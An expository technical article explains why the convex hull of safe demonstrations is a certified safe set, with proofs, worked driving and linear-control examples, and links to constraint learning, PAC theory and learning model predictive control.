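# Convex hulls of safe demonstrations as certified safe sets

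## Demonstrations, constraints and convex hulls

Learning constraints from demonstrations means inferring safety rules from recorded behaviour instead of taking them from a written specification. Engineers use it when people follow a rule reliably but cannot state it precisely enough for a machine, such as how far to stay behind the car ahead in heavy rain. Researchers in control theory and in reinforcement learning (the training of decision-making programs by reward) have proposed many methods. A simpler one relies mostly on the geometric fact that if the set of safe behaviours has no dents or holes, anything between safe examples is also safe.

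Suppose several drivers are recorded at a crossroads. One turns left, another turns right and likes to drive briskly, and a third turns right but brakes early. Their destinations and preferences differ, but they all stay within the same unwritten limits on speed and on distance to other cars. A program must now drive straight across, which none of the recorded drivers did. The problem is to determine which ways of doing so are certain to stay within the limits. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) posed the problem in this form and simulated it.

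A *safe demonstration* is a recorded state, trajectory or policy that satisfies the real constraints, even if it performs its task poorly. For example, a drive that misses a turn but endangers no one is still a safe demonstration. The *true safe set* contains everything that satisfies those constraints, and the learner has no direct access to it. The *certified set* contains what one can prove safe from the demonstrations and the stated assumptions alone.

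### Limits on states and limits on averages

A speed limit applies at every moment, so driving slowly for the rest of a trip does not make up for ten seconds of speeding. Such constraints restrict the *state*, the list of numbers that describes the system at one instant, such as position and speed. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write the strict version as $P[c(s_t,a_t) \le \xi] = 1$ for every time step $t$, which means that with probability one, the cost $c$ of the current state and action stays at or below the threshold $\xi$. They add that a threshold that varies over time covers a speed limit that changes along the road.

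Other limits apply to a total. The operator of a fleet may accept that a car sometimes ends up close behind another one, and care about how often it happens. The usual model for this is a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP), a sequential decision problem in which expected cumulative costs must stay below thresholds. At each step the system is in some state $s_t$, the agent picks an action $a_t$, and chance determines the next state, with odds that depend on the two. A *policy* $\pi$ is the agent's rule for picking: it gives the probability of each action in each state. A *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less, so that step $t$ has weight $\gamma^t$. The expected cumulative cost of a policy under the $j$-th cost function is

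$$J_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

and the policy is safe if $J_j(\pi) \le \xi_j$ for every $j$.

*Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) lists these as the two main types of safety specification in reinforcement learning, and a certificate for one guarantees something quite different from a certificate for the other. A policy can meet a limit on its average cost while exceeding it badly on rare occasions. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls such limits soft because some trajectories may cost more than the threshold as long as others cost less. An average limit becomes a hard one only when costs cannot be negative and the threshold is zero, because any costly state that the policy reaches with positive probability would then push the expectation above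 zero.

For thresholds in between, a cap on the expected number of visits to unsafe states during a trip implies the same cap on the probability of any violation, but not the reverse. The probability of at least one visit never exceeds the expected number of visits, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to relate the two formulations, so capping the expected number at 0.01 also caps the probability at 0.01. But a policy that spends fifty steps in unsafe states on one trip in a hundred has a violation probability of 0.01 and an expected count of 0.5. With discounting, the implication is slightly weaker. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a suitable cumulative constraint implies the probabilistic one up to an error that vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, and also stresses that the two are not equivalent.

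### Turning a policy into a point

A state such as (position, speed) is already a point in space. A policy is not, and one has to turn it into a point before geometry can say anything about it. The *occupancy measure* $\mu_\pi(s,a)$ does this. It is the expected discounted number of times that the policy visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, and the cumulative cost is linear in it:

$$J_j(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\, c_j(s,a)$$

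The entries of the occupancy measure in Lindner and colleagues' paper add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$. Liu and colleagues multiply the measure by $1-\gamma$ so that its entries add up to one.

With many states the occupancy measure is a very long list, so researchers usually summarise each state and action by a few *features*, numbers between 0 and 1. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, suggested for driving such features as whether the car has just collided with another and whether it is in the middle lane. They defined the *feature expectations* of a policy as the vector of expected discounted sums of these features:

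$$f(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t f(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Abbeel and Ng used the feature expectation vector $f(\pi)$ to summarise how much reward a policy earns, and Lindner and colleagues use it for costs. If each cost is a weighted sum of features, $c_j = \phi_j \cdot f$, then $J_j(\pi) = \phi_j \cdot f(\pi)$, so $f(\pi)$ contains all the information about the policy that affects its safety, even when the weights $\phi_j$ are unknown. With finitely many states and actions, this assumption loses no generality, because the occupancy measure itself can serve as the feature expectations.

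In a small example, a trip lasts three steps, after which the car parks permanently. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the steps have weights 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The road is clear at the first and third steps. At the second, the car has a 50% chance of being close behind another car. Driver A goes fast on a clear road and slow behind a car. One feature measures speed (0.8 for fast, 0.4 for slow), and the other is 1 when the car is close behind another and 0 otherwise.

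| Situation and action | Expected discounted visits | Speed feature | Closeness feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road, fast | 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Close behind a car, slow | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Parked | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

The second column is the occupancy measure, which sums to $1/(1-0.5) = 2$. Multiplying it by each feature column and adding gives $f(\pi) = (1.3,\ 0.25)$. Suppose the hidden cost is half the speed feature plus half the closeness feature, with a threshold of 0.8. Driver A's cumulative cost is then $0.65 + 0.125 = 0.775$, just under the threshold. An observer who knows neither the weights nor the threshold can still compute the point $(1.3,\ 0.25)$.

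### Convex sets and convex hulls

A set is *convex* if it contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points. A filled disc is convex. A crescent is not, and neither is the open ground around a tree, because the straight line from one side of the tree to the other passes through the trunk. The *convex hull* of a group of points is the smallest convex set that contains them all. If the points are nails in a flat board, a rubber band stretched around them encloses the hull. The nails where the band bends are the *vertices*, and the straight stretches between them are the *facets*. Removing the nails inside the band would not change the hull. In three dimensions the hull looks like a cut gemstone, with the corners as vertices and the flat faces as facets. The same terms apply in any number of dimensions.

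The convex hull of points $x_1, \dots, x_k$ is the set of all their weighted averages $\lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k$, where the weights $\lambda_i$ are nonnegative and sum to one. It is also the set of all points that satisfy a list of linear inequalities $a \cdot x \le b$, one for each facet (provided the points do not all lie in one hyperplane). The first description is useful in proofs, and the second is useful in computation because a planner can test a candidate point against each inequality in turn.

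We can add two drivers to the example. B is slow and rarely close to anyone, at $(0.5,\ 0.25)$, and C is slow but often close behind other cars, at $(0.5,\ 1.05)$. Both meet the hidden limit. The hull of A, B and C is the triangle where speed is at least 0.5, closeness is at least 0.25, and their sum is at most 1.55. A new policy at $(0.9,\ 0.45)$ lies inside the triangle because it satisfies all three inequalities. It is also the average of A, B and C with weights ½, ¼ and ¼.

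A policy at $(1.3,\ 1.05)$, as fast as A and as close as C, lies outside the triangle. No demonstration combines these two values, and the policy's hidden cost is 1.175, far over the limit. Separate caps on speed and closeness would have allowed it. A policy slower than all three drivers is also outside, even though slower driving is safer by the hidden cost. Only the triangle's slanted facet resembles a real rule (the true limit on the sum is 1.6), while the other two mark where the data stop.

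### Why safe examples leave the constraint open

The *version space* is the set of all candidate constraints that are consistent with the demonstrations. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) gives its size for a 5 × 5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, where the demonstrations are shortest safe paths. Before any demonstration, each cell may be safe or unsafe, so there are $2^{25}$ candidates, about 33.6 million. Each new cell that a path crosses must be safe, which halves the number of candidates. After one demonstration 262,144 candidates remained, and after four, 256.

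That last number is $2^8$, because no path had entered eight of the cells, and the unsafe cells could be any subset of those eight. More safe paths could show that a cell is safe only by crossing it. Without an assumption about the shape of the constraint, the certified set therefore contains only the 17 visited cells.

Chou and colleagues also used what they knew of the demonstrators' aims. If each demonstrator takes the shortest permitted path, any shorter path to the same goal must break a constraint. Adding these inferred unsafe paths cut the 256 candidates to 3, which no further task could have distinguished.

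In systems with momentum, safe demonstrations can leave the constraint ambiguous even when the learner knows the demonstrator's aims. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver steering through a forest. A car heading for a trunk at full speed from a metre away has not crashed yet, but it can no longer avoid crashing. Safe drivers never enter that state, so a driver who avoids trees behaves exactly like one who avoids both trees and every state from which a crash is inevitable. Qadri and colleagues prove that the two constraints lead to the same solutions, so safe expert demonstrations alone cannot distinguish them. The states from which a crash is inevitable depend on how the demonstrator's car brakes and steers, so a constraint learned from one car may be wrong for another.

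An assumption about shape shrinks the version space in a different way. Strike out every candidate whose safe set is not convex. Two safe points now settle the whole segment between them, although no demonstrator has been anywhere along it. (In the grid with the U-shaped region the assumption would be false, and the conclusion would be worthless.)

### A certificate from safe examples alone

Unsafe examples would quickly narrow down what the constraint could be, but recording them means violating it, for example by crashing a car. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, point out that even a leading method for learning from fixed recordings uses data from policies that may violate the constraint, and that such data can be difficult or unsafe to collect. Their own method generates likely violations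 from safe demonstrations. It fits a local model of the system's motion to the demonstrations, then uses the model to generate nearby behaviour with a higher reward, on the reasoning that an expert who passed up a better option was probably not allowed to take it. The method still requires demonstrations that are locally optimal, meaning that no small permitted change would improve them, and its main version also requires the reward.

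Work in this field normally assumes that the reward is known. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) defines the problem as recovering the constraint that an expert satisfies while maximising a known reward. The reason, according to Liu and colleagues, is that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same demonstrations. A driver who never overtakes, for example, may be obeying a rule or may have plenty of time. Fixing the reward removes much of that ambiguity, but recordings of drivers do not include their reward functions, and a wrong guess about the reward leads to wrong conclusions about safety. If the reward is assumed to be a short trip but the driver was taking the scenic route, the shorter road is wrongly inferred to be forbidden.

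Suboptimal demonstrations cause a similar problem. Chou and colleagues allow a demonstration to cost up to $1+\delta$ times the optimum, so only trajectories that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by $1+\delta$ are certain to be unsafe. A large $\delta$ may leave few such trajectories to learn from.

The convex hull requires none of this. It marks out a region in which one can act safely without knowing where danger begins. Lindner and colleagues' method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), certifies the hull of demonstrated feature expectations as safe. This guarantee holds even if the demonstrators' rewards are unknown, differ from one another and are poorly optimized. The rewards do affect how much of the true safe set the hull covers.

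Every point in the convex hull of safe demonstrations is safe if the demonstrations really are safe and the true safe set is convex in the chosen coordinates. These coordinates are quantities such as position and speed for a limit on states, and feature expectations for a limit on average costs. Whether the safe set is convex can depend on which coordinates are chosen. A circular road is not convex on a map, because the straight line between two cars on opposite sides cuts across the infield. The same road is an interval when described only by distance from the centre, and is therefore convex.

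## Proof that the hull is safe and that nothing larger can be certified

States and policies are now both points in $d$-dimensional space, so one proof covers both. Let $x_1, \dots, x_k$ be the demonstrations, $S$ their convex hull and $F$ the true safe set. If $F$ is convex and contains every demonstration, it contains all of $S$. Without further knowledge of $F$, no one can certify any point outside $S$.

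### From two demonstrations to any number

With one demonstration there is nothing to prove, and with two the claim is just the definition of a convex set. The rest follows by induction. Assume that the claim holds for $k-1$ demonstrations, and take any point $x = \lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k$ in the hull of $k$ of them. If $\lambda_k = 1$, then $x$ is the demonstration $x_k$ and is safe. Otherwise, leave out $x_k$ and rescale the other weights so that they sum to one again:

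$$y = \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \frac{\lambda_i}{1-\lambda_k}\, x_i$$

The point $y$ is safe by assumption. Since $x = (1-\lambda_k)\,y + \lambda_k x_k$, the point $x$ lies on the segment between the safe points $y$ and $x_k$, so it is safe.

In the driving example, the policy at $(0.9,\ 0.45)$ averages drivers A, B and C with weights ½, ¼ and ¼. Averaging A and B alone, with weights ⅔ and ⅓, gives a point at about $(1.03,\ 0.25)$, which is safe because it lies between A and B. The policy is a quarter of the way from that point to C.

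The proof is even shorter for linear limits of the form $a \cdot x \le b$. If every demonstration has $a \cdot x_i \le b$, then for any $x$ in the hull, $a \cdot x$ is a weighted average of numbers that are at most $b$, so it is also at most $b$. Lindner and colleagues use this argument for policies, applying it to each cost function separately.

The result holds with certainty for any number of demonstrations and any number of constraints, even if the number of constraints is unknown. When the points are states, however, it shows only that each point of the hull is safe at the moment the system is there. It does not show whether a moving system can stay in the hull.

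### A single limit that excludes any other point

For any point $z$ outside the hull, there is a linear limit that every demonstration satisfies and $z$ violates. The boundary of this limit is a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions, a plane in three) that separates $z$ from the hull.

Let $p$ be the point of $S$ nearest to $z$. Set $a = z - p$ and $b = a \cdot p$, and consider the limit $a \cdot x \le b$. The point $z$ violates it, because $a \cdot z - b = a \cdot (z-p) = \|z-p\|^2$, which is positive. Suppose some point $x$ of the hull violated it too. Moving from $p$ a small fraction $t$ of the way towards $x$ would change the squared distance to $z$ from $\|a\|^2$ to

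$$\|a\|^2 - 2t\,a\cdot(x-p) + t^2\|x-p\|^2$$

For small enough $t$ this is less than $\|a\|^2$, because $a \cdot (x-p)$ is positive. But the segment from $p$ to $x$ lies in the hull, so $p$ would not be the nearest point. Hence every point of the hull satisfies the limit.

The policy at $(1.3,\ 1.05)$ is as fast as A and as close as C. Its nearest point in the triangle is $(0.9,\ 0.65)$, so the construction gives the limit "speed plus closeness at most 1.55", which defines the slanted facet. For a slow policy at $(0.3,\ 0.25)$, the nearest point is driver B, and the limit is a minimum speed of 0.5. This would be an unusual traffic rule, but all three drivers comply with it and no assumption so far excludes it.

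The true constraint could be the one just constructed, so $z$ cannot be certified. A shorter proof is that the hull is itself convex and contains the demonstrations, so it could be the entire true safe set. The hyperplane argument proves the stronger result that an engineer can certify nothing outside the hull even when they know the true constraint is a single linear limit with unknown weights and threshold.

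Knowing that the demonstrators were optimal does not let us certify a larger set if their rewards are unknown. Lindner and colleagues state as a corollary that, for any policy outside the hull, there are rewards and costs under which all the demonstrated policies are optimal and that policy is unsafe. The rewards can be constant, because every safe policy is then optimal.

However, knowing that the demonstrations are optimal lets us identify some policies as *unsafe*. Lindner and colleagues prove this for linear rewards, provided that each demonstrator's reward differs between at least two of the demonstrations. Suppose driver A chose the best permitted policy for A's own reward. Then moving from B or C to A cannot lower that reward, and neither can continuing past A in the same direction. Combining a small step past A in each of these two directions leads to $(1.38,\ 0.21)$, which A would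 have preferred, so it must be forbidden.

In the example this conclusion is false. The hidden cost at $(1.38,\ 0.21)$ is 0.795, just within the threshold of 0.8. Driver A had a cost of 0.775, slightly below the threshold, and was not optimal. The mistake would lead a planner to avoid a safe policy, but the certificate for the hull would still be correct.

### The smallest consistent candidate

Every convex set that contains the demonstrations contains their hull, and the hull is itself such a set. The hull is therefore the intersection of all candidates in the version space, which are the convex safe sets consistent with the demonstrations. Candidates differ on every point outside the hull, because the hull excludes the point and the candidate with no constraints includes it. *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Darnstädt, 2014) calls the set of points on which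 candidates differ the *disagreement region*. When the only information is safe demonstrations and convexity, this region is everything outside the hull, so no point can be proved unsafe.

The computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who introduced version spaces, described them by their most specific and most general members. Here the most specific member is the hull and the most general is the whole space. The *closure algorithm* always picks the most specific member. *Learning Nested Differences of Intersection-Closed Concept Classes* (Helmbold, Sloan and Warmuth, 1990) describes it as the standard algorithm for *intersection-closed* classes. These are collections of candidate sets in which the intersection of all candidates containing some given examples is again a candidate. Convex sets have this property, so there is always a single smallest candidate.

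In *A New PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, Auer and Ortner (2007) define the algorithm's output as the intersection of all candidate sets consistent with the positive examples, which here are the safe ones. They note that for convex sets this is the convex hull. They also prove that the output never includes a negative example if the true set belongs to the class. This holds even if the algorithm sees no negative examples.

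A learner has *one-sided error* if it may leave out safe points but never includes an unsafe one. Helmbold and colleagues cite a 1987 theorem by Natarajan that gives the conditions for such learning on finite domains. The class must be intersection-closed, and its *VC dimension* must grow no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the candidates can divide into "in" and "out" in every possible way.

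Convex sets in the plane have infinite VC dimension because, for any finite set of points on a circle, the hull of any subset excludes all the other points. Even a thousand safe points on the circle therefore do not determine whether another point on it is safe. This limits how much of the true safe set the hull is guaranteed to cover, but it does not affect whether the hull is safe.

Single linear limits have a small VC dimension, but they are not intersection-closed, since two half-planes can overlap in a wedge, which is not a half-plane. Helmbold and colleagues note that any such class can be embedded in a larger intersection-closed one, possibly with a much higher VC dimension. For half-spaces, adding all the intersections produces the closed convex sets. This is why knowing there is only one linear limit did not enlarge the certified set.

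It is much harder to build a learner that is also right whenever it labels a point unsafe, and that otherwise abstains. Kivinen (1992), in *Problems in Computational Learning Theory*, studied "reliable and probably useful" learning, in which every definite answer must be correct and abstentions must be rare. No finite sample size is enough to learn rectangles in this sense, even though the examples include points outside the rectangle.

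If the points are drawn uniformly from an unknown convex set $C$, the hull is the maximum likelihood estimate of $C$ (Brunel, 2017, *Methods for Estimation of Convex Sets*). The likelihood of $n$ points is $|C|^{-n}$ if $C$ contains them all and zero otherwise, where $|C|$ is the volume of $C$, so the smallest convex set that contains the points has the highest likelihood. Brunel adds that the hull always underestimates the true set and that some statisticians have therefore considered enlarging it. An enlarged hull may well be a better estimate of the true safe set, but it is no longer a certificate, because some convex constraint consistent with the data excludes part of it.

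The closure algorithm also tolerates a kind of data contamination that can make other learners fail. A company might record the drives of its own certified policies and later mistake them for human demonstrations. This would not change the certified set, because adding points already in the hull does not change the hull. *Learning in an Echo Chamber* (2025) analyses learners that sometimes receive their own earlier answers in place of true labels. If such a learner must choose its hypotheses from the class, it can succeed only when the class is intersection-closed or almost so; otherwise, its errors grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

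### Certifying more with stronger assumptions

Each further assumption about the constraint removes candidates from the version space, so the intersection of those that remain either stays the same or grows. Prior knowledge can therefore replace some additional demonstrations.

Suppose the safe set is an axis-aligned box, where each coordinate has its own lower and upper limits, independent of the others, as the temperature and pressure of a tank might. Two demonstrations at $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$ show that both coordinates may take any value from 0 to 1, which certifies the whole unit square. Their convex hull is only the diagonal, which has no area. In 20 dimensions, two demonstrations at opposite corners of a cube would certify the entire cube. The hull would cover the cube only if there were a demonstration at each of its 1,048,576 corners, because no corner is an average of the others.

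The closure algorithm also learns boxes efficiently. Darnstädt proved that it needs as few examples as theoretically possible for every intersection-closed class of finite VC dimension, which Auer and Ortner had left open. For a class of VC dimension $v$, a number of random examples proportional to $(v + \log(1/\delta))/\varepsilon$ is enough to keep the error rate below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. The class of boxes in $d$ dimensions has $v = 2d$.

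But the box assumption has to be true. In the driving example, assuming a box would certify the policy at $(1.3,\ 1.05)$, which breaks the hidden limit.

Sometimes an engineer knows the weights of a constraint but not its threshold. Auer and Ortner include this case among their examples, as intersections of half-spaces with fixed orientations. The smallest consistent threshold in each direction is then the highest value that any demonstration reached. If the three drivers are known to share a limit on speed plus closeness, every policy with a sum of at most 1.55 is certified, including policies slower than all three drivers.

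Often one knows even less, for example only that increasing a feature never makes a policy safer. Suppose the features are the share of time spent speeding and the share spent following too closely, and the demonstrations are at $(0.2,\ 0)$ and $(0,\ 0.2)$. Their hull is the segment between them, where the two shares add up to 0.2. It excludes $(0,0)$, a policy that never speeds or tailgates. Only a constraint that requires a minimum amount of speeding or tailgating would forbid this policy.

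If we also assume that no cost falls when a feature rises, then any point that is no higher than some hull point in every coordinate is safe, because it costs no more than that hull point. The certified set then grows from the segment to the triangle below it, which includes $(0,0)$.

This triangle is again the largest set one can certify. For a point outside it, the nearest-point construction, applied to the hull and everything componentwise below it, gives a separating constraint. None of the constraint's weights can be negative. If one were, lowering that coordinate would increase the weighted sum without bound, but the lowered points remain in the set and must satisfy the constraint. The separating constraint is therefore itself a cost that rises with the features.

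| Assumption about the true safe set | Certified set | Is (0, 0) certified? | Is (0.2, 0.2) certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The two demonstrations | No | No |
| Convex | The segment between them | No | No |
| Convex, with costs that rise in every feature | The triangle with corners (0, 0), (0.2, 0) and (0, 0.2) | Yes | No |
| Axis-aligned box | The square with corners (0, 0) and (0.2, 0.2) | Yes | Yes |

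The example also exposes a gap in the maximality corollary of Lindner and colleagues. They define costs as numbers between 0 and 1, but their proof turns the facets of the hull into costs whose weights can be negative. If costs cannot be negative, any threshold that admits the two demonstrations is at least zero. A policy at $(0,0)$ has a cost of zero, so it is safe under every permitted constraint even though it lies outside the hull.

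Adding a feature that always equals 1 closes the gap, because one minus half the sum of the two original features is then a valid cost between 0 and 1. Its average over time is 0.9 for both demonstrations and 1 for the policy at $(0,0)$, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes that policy. The occupancy measure doesn't need this addition because its entries always add up to the same total. The hull is safe either way, and only the claim that nothing larger can be certified depends on which costs are possible.

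### Why safe points cannot confirm convexity

These results assume that $F$ is convex, which safe demonstrations can never establish. The hull of any finite number of demonstrations, at two or more different points, contains points that nobody has demonstrated. A hole around one of these points can be small enough to miss every demonstration. The data are then consistent with both the full hull, which is convex, and the hull with the hole, which is not. More demonstrations can force the hole to be smaller or somewhere else, but they can't rule it out, because a finite number of points never fills a segment.

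By contrast, one known unsafe point inside the hull refutes the convexity of $F$, because if $F$ were convex, that point would be safe. A tree between two demonstrated paths is a simple example. The refutation needs at most $d+1$ demonstrations, where $d$ is the dimension of the hull, because by Carathéodory's theorem any point in the hull is a weighted average of at most that many. The hull then certifies nothing beyond the demonstrations themselves unless a weaker assumption replaces convexity.

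Methods that assume nothing about the true set need a different kind of data. In *Reliable Agnostic Learning*, Kalai et al. (2009) study classifiers that avoid false positives without assuming anything about the function being learned. One of their algorithms uses membership queries, meaning it chooses points and obtains their labels. For a safety constraint, this could mean trying behaviour that turns out to be unsafe.

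Even with labelled unsafe points, testing convexity by sampling takes a lot of data in high dimensions. *Sample-based high-dimensional convexity testing* (2017) considers random points from a normal distribution in $n$ dimensions, each labelled as inside or outside an unknown set. The test must detect sets that differ substantially from every convex set. If it must also always accept convex sets, it can reject only when the sample contains an outside point in the hull of inside points, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with $n$. Allowing occasional errors in both directions reduces this number, but it is still exponential in $\sqrt{n}$.

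The situation is similar when each of the $n$ coordinates can only be −1, 0 or 1. *Testing and Learning Convex Sets in the Ternary Hypercube* (2023) proves that a test that never rejects a convex set needs $3^{\Theta(n)}$ random samples. Up to a constant factor in the exponent, that is as many as it takes to see all $3^n$ points. With dozens of features, convexity therefore has to be justified by the form of the constraint, such as a limit on an expected cost that is linear in the features.

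## Proof for systems that move: when a controller can stay inside the hull

A car three metres from a wall and moving toward it at three metres per second satisfies the constraint "distance at least zero". If it moves in one-second steps and full braking lowers its speed by one metre per second after each step, it needs 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres to stop, so it will hit the wall whatever the driver does.

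Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) define the two properties separately in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*. Their *safe set* contains the states that satisfy the constraints now, and a policy's *feasible set* contains the states from which that policy will keep satisfying them forever. They test this on the same braking problem, and find the largest possible feasible set by simulating full braking from a dense grid of distances and speeds. They then ran five learned controllers from 15 starting states, and three of the controllers failed to stop in time from at least one starting state.

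The car's motion is linear and the limit on distance is convex, so the hull theorem for states applies, but it guarantees very little here. Written as (distance, speed), a car at rest against the wall is at $(0,0)$ and the doomed car is at $(3,3)$. Both points satisfy the constraint, and so does every point on the segment between them, but a crash is unavoidable from every point on the segment with a speed above one metre per second.

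Certifying a system's behaviour requires a set of states that the system can stay in. A set is *control invariant* if, from every state in it, some allowed input (the control engineer's word for an action) keeps the next state in the set. If every state in the set also satisfies the constraints, a controller that starts there can satisfy them forever.

### Averaging the inputs

*Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2017) builds such a set from recorded runs of a linear system. The next state is $x' = Ax + Bu$, where $x$ is the current state, $u$ is the input, and $A$ and $B$ are fixed matrices. States must stay in a convex set $X$ and inputs in a convex set $U$. The system performs the same task many times, and the controller stores every state and input. A run is successful if it converges to an equilibrium, a state in which the system stays at rest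 with zero input. The convex hull of the states from all successful runs is control invariant.

To prove this, take any point $x = \lambda_1 x_1 + \dots + \lambda_k x_k$ in the hull, where the $x_i$ are stored states. Let $u_i$ be the input that the controller applied in state $x_i$, and let $x_i'$ be the state that followed. Now average the inputs with the same weights, $u = \lambda_1 u_1 + \dots + \lambda_k u_k$. This input is allowed because $U$ is convex. It leads to

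$$Ax + Bu = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\,(Ax_i + Bu_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \lambda_i\, x_i'$$

Each $x_i'$ is a stored state, the next one in the same run, so the new state is also in the hull. The same argument applies at every later step, so the system can stay in the hull forever. The hull lies inside $X$ because $X$ is convex and contains all the stored states.

The controller can also keep the same weights for the whole run. After any number of steps, the system's state is then the weighted average of the states that the stored runs reached after the same number of steps. Since all of those runs approach the equilibrium, the new run does too.

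As an example, take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The state is (position, velocity). Each step adds the velocity to the position and the input to the velocity. Rosolia and Borrelli use this system in their simulation, with positions and velocities limited to between −4 and 4 and inputs to between −1 and 1. Suppose two runs bring the system to rest at the origin, one from $(-2,1)$ and one from $(2,0)$. A third run starts halfway between their starting states and applies the average of their two inputs at each step.

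| Step | First run | Input | Second run | Input | Third run | Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−2, 1) | −0.5 | (2, 0) | −1 | (0, 0.5) | −0.75 |
| 1 | (−1, 0.5) | 0 | (2, −1) | 0 | (0.5, −0.25) | 0 |
| 2 | (−0.5, 0.5) | −0.5 | (1, −1) | 1 | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.25 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

In the third run, which starts from $(0, 0.5)$, the position becomes $0 + 0.5 = 0.5$ and the velocity becomes $0.5 - 0.75 = -0.25$. This new state is the midpoint of $(-1, 0.5)$ and $(2, -1)$. The controller can compute the averaged inputs from the recordings alone, without knowing $A$ or $B$, but the system has to be linear.

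### The hull as the end point of a plan

Averaged inputs can only blend earlier runs, so Rosolia and Borrelli use *model predictive control* to improve on those runs. At every step, the controller observes the state, plans a fixed number of steps ahead and applies only the first input of the plan. Short plans are quick to compute, but a controller that plans only four steps ahead may bring the system to a state where no allowed input avoids a violation at the fifth step.

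Their controller avoids such dead ends by requiring every plan to end in the hull of the stored states, which serves as its *terminal set*. If there is a valid plan now, the controller can build one for the next step by dropping the input just applied, keeping the rest, and adding the averaged input at the end, which keeps the last state in the hull. A valid plan also exists at the start of each run, because every run starts from the same state and the opening steps of an earlier run are a valid plan. By induction, the controller always has a valid plan.

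After each successful run, the controller adds the new states to the store and deletes none. Adding points cannot shrink their hull, so the terminal set never shrinks from one run to the next. The planner estimates the cost of finishing the task from any point in the hull by averaging the costs recorded from the stored states. With this estimate, the cost never rises from one run to the next.

In the simulation, the initial run from $(-3.95, -0.05)$ had a cost of 57.20, and the next run had a cost of 49.93. With four-step plans, the controller settled after eight runs on a trajectory within about 0.00001 of the optimal one. With two-step plans, it took 44 runs to settle, and its trajectory was still up to 0.26 away from the optimal one, although its cost was only 0.13% above the optimum.

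Rosolia and Borrelli's planner is given the limits $X$ and $U$ in advance. It checks the intermediate states of a plan against $X$ and only the last one against the hull. The system can therefore leave the hull and return, and the new states it visits enlarge the hull. A learner that must infer the state limits from demonstrations cannot do this, because it has no proof that states outside the hull are safe. It must keep the whole plan inside the hull, so its own runs never enlarge the hull, which can grow only when someone supplies new demonstrations. The invariance proof still holds for such a learner, because the proof uses the convexity of $X$, not its exact boundary.

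### What the resting point and the input limits are for

The proof needs a stored successor for every stored state. A run that ends at rest meets this requirement because its final state, the equilibrium, is its own successor. If the second run's recording had stopped after one step, it would contain only $(2,0)$ and $(2,-1)$, whose hull is the segment between them. From $(2,-1)$, the next position is 1 whatever the input, so the system leaves the segment at the next step. Safe recordings that stop mid-motion therefore certify states as safe but don't guarantee that a controller can keep the system inside their hull.

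The 2017 theorem assumes infinitely long runs, but the simulation ends a run when the predicted remaining cost falls below $10^{-8}$ and the system is almost at rest. A recording that reaches the equilibrium exactly, like the two in the table, does not have this small discrepancy.

Convex input limits guarantee that the averaged input is available. If the motor in the example had only the four settings that appear in the first two runs (−1, −0.5, 0 and 1), it could not apply −0.75 at the midpoint. Another setting might still keep the system in the hull, but the proof would no longer guarantee that one exists. Convex state limits guarantee that the hull contains no forbidden state, such as a position inside an obstacle between two recorded paths.

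### Disturbances

The proof also assumes that the same input in the same state always has the same effect. This no longer holds if a disturbance $w$, such as a gust of wind, also affects the system, so that $x' = Ax + Bu + w$. In the example, the largest position in the hull is 2, and from $(2,0)$ the next position without a disturbance is 2 for every input. If $w$ can shift each coordinate by up to 0.1, it can move the system to position 2.1, outside the hull.

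Rosolia, Zhang and Borrelli (2019), in *Robust Learning Model Predictive Control for Linear Systems Performing Iterative Tasks*, explain that a stored run reflects only one sequence of disturbances, so returning to a stored state and repeating the input may lead to a state that is neither stored nor safe. For each state the system visited, they therefore also compute and store the *robust reachable sets*, which contain every state the system could have reached over the next few steps under the planned policy and any possible disturbance. The policy must end in the previous certified set whatever the disturbances. The first certified set is a small region around the goal in which a simple controller is known to keep the system. Each new set is the hull of all the reachable sets together with the previous set.

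Averaging works again in this larger hull. Each of its corners $v_i$ has an input $u_i$ for which $Av_i + Bu_i + w$ stays in the hull under every disturbance $w$. For a point $x$ that is a weighted average of corners, apply the same average of inputs:

$$Ax + Bu + w = \sum_i \lambda_i\,(Av_i + Bu_i + w)$$

The same disturbance can go into every term because the weights sum to one. The right-hand side is a weighted average of points in the hull, so the next state is in the hull.

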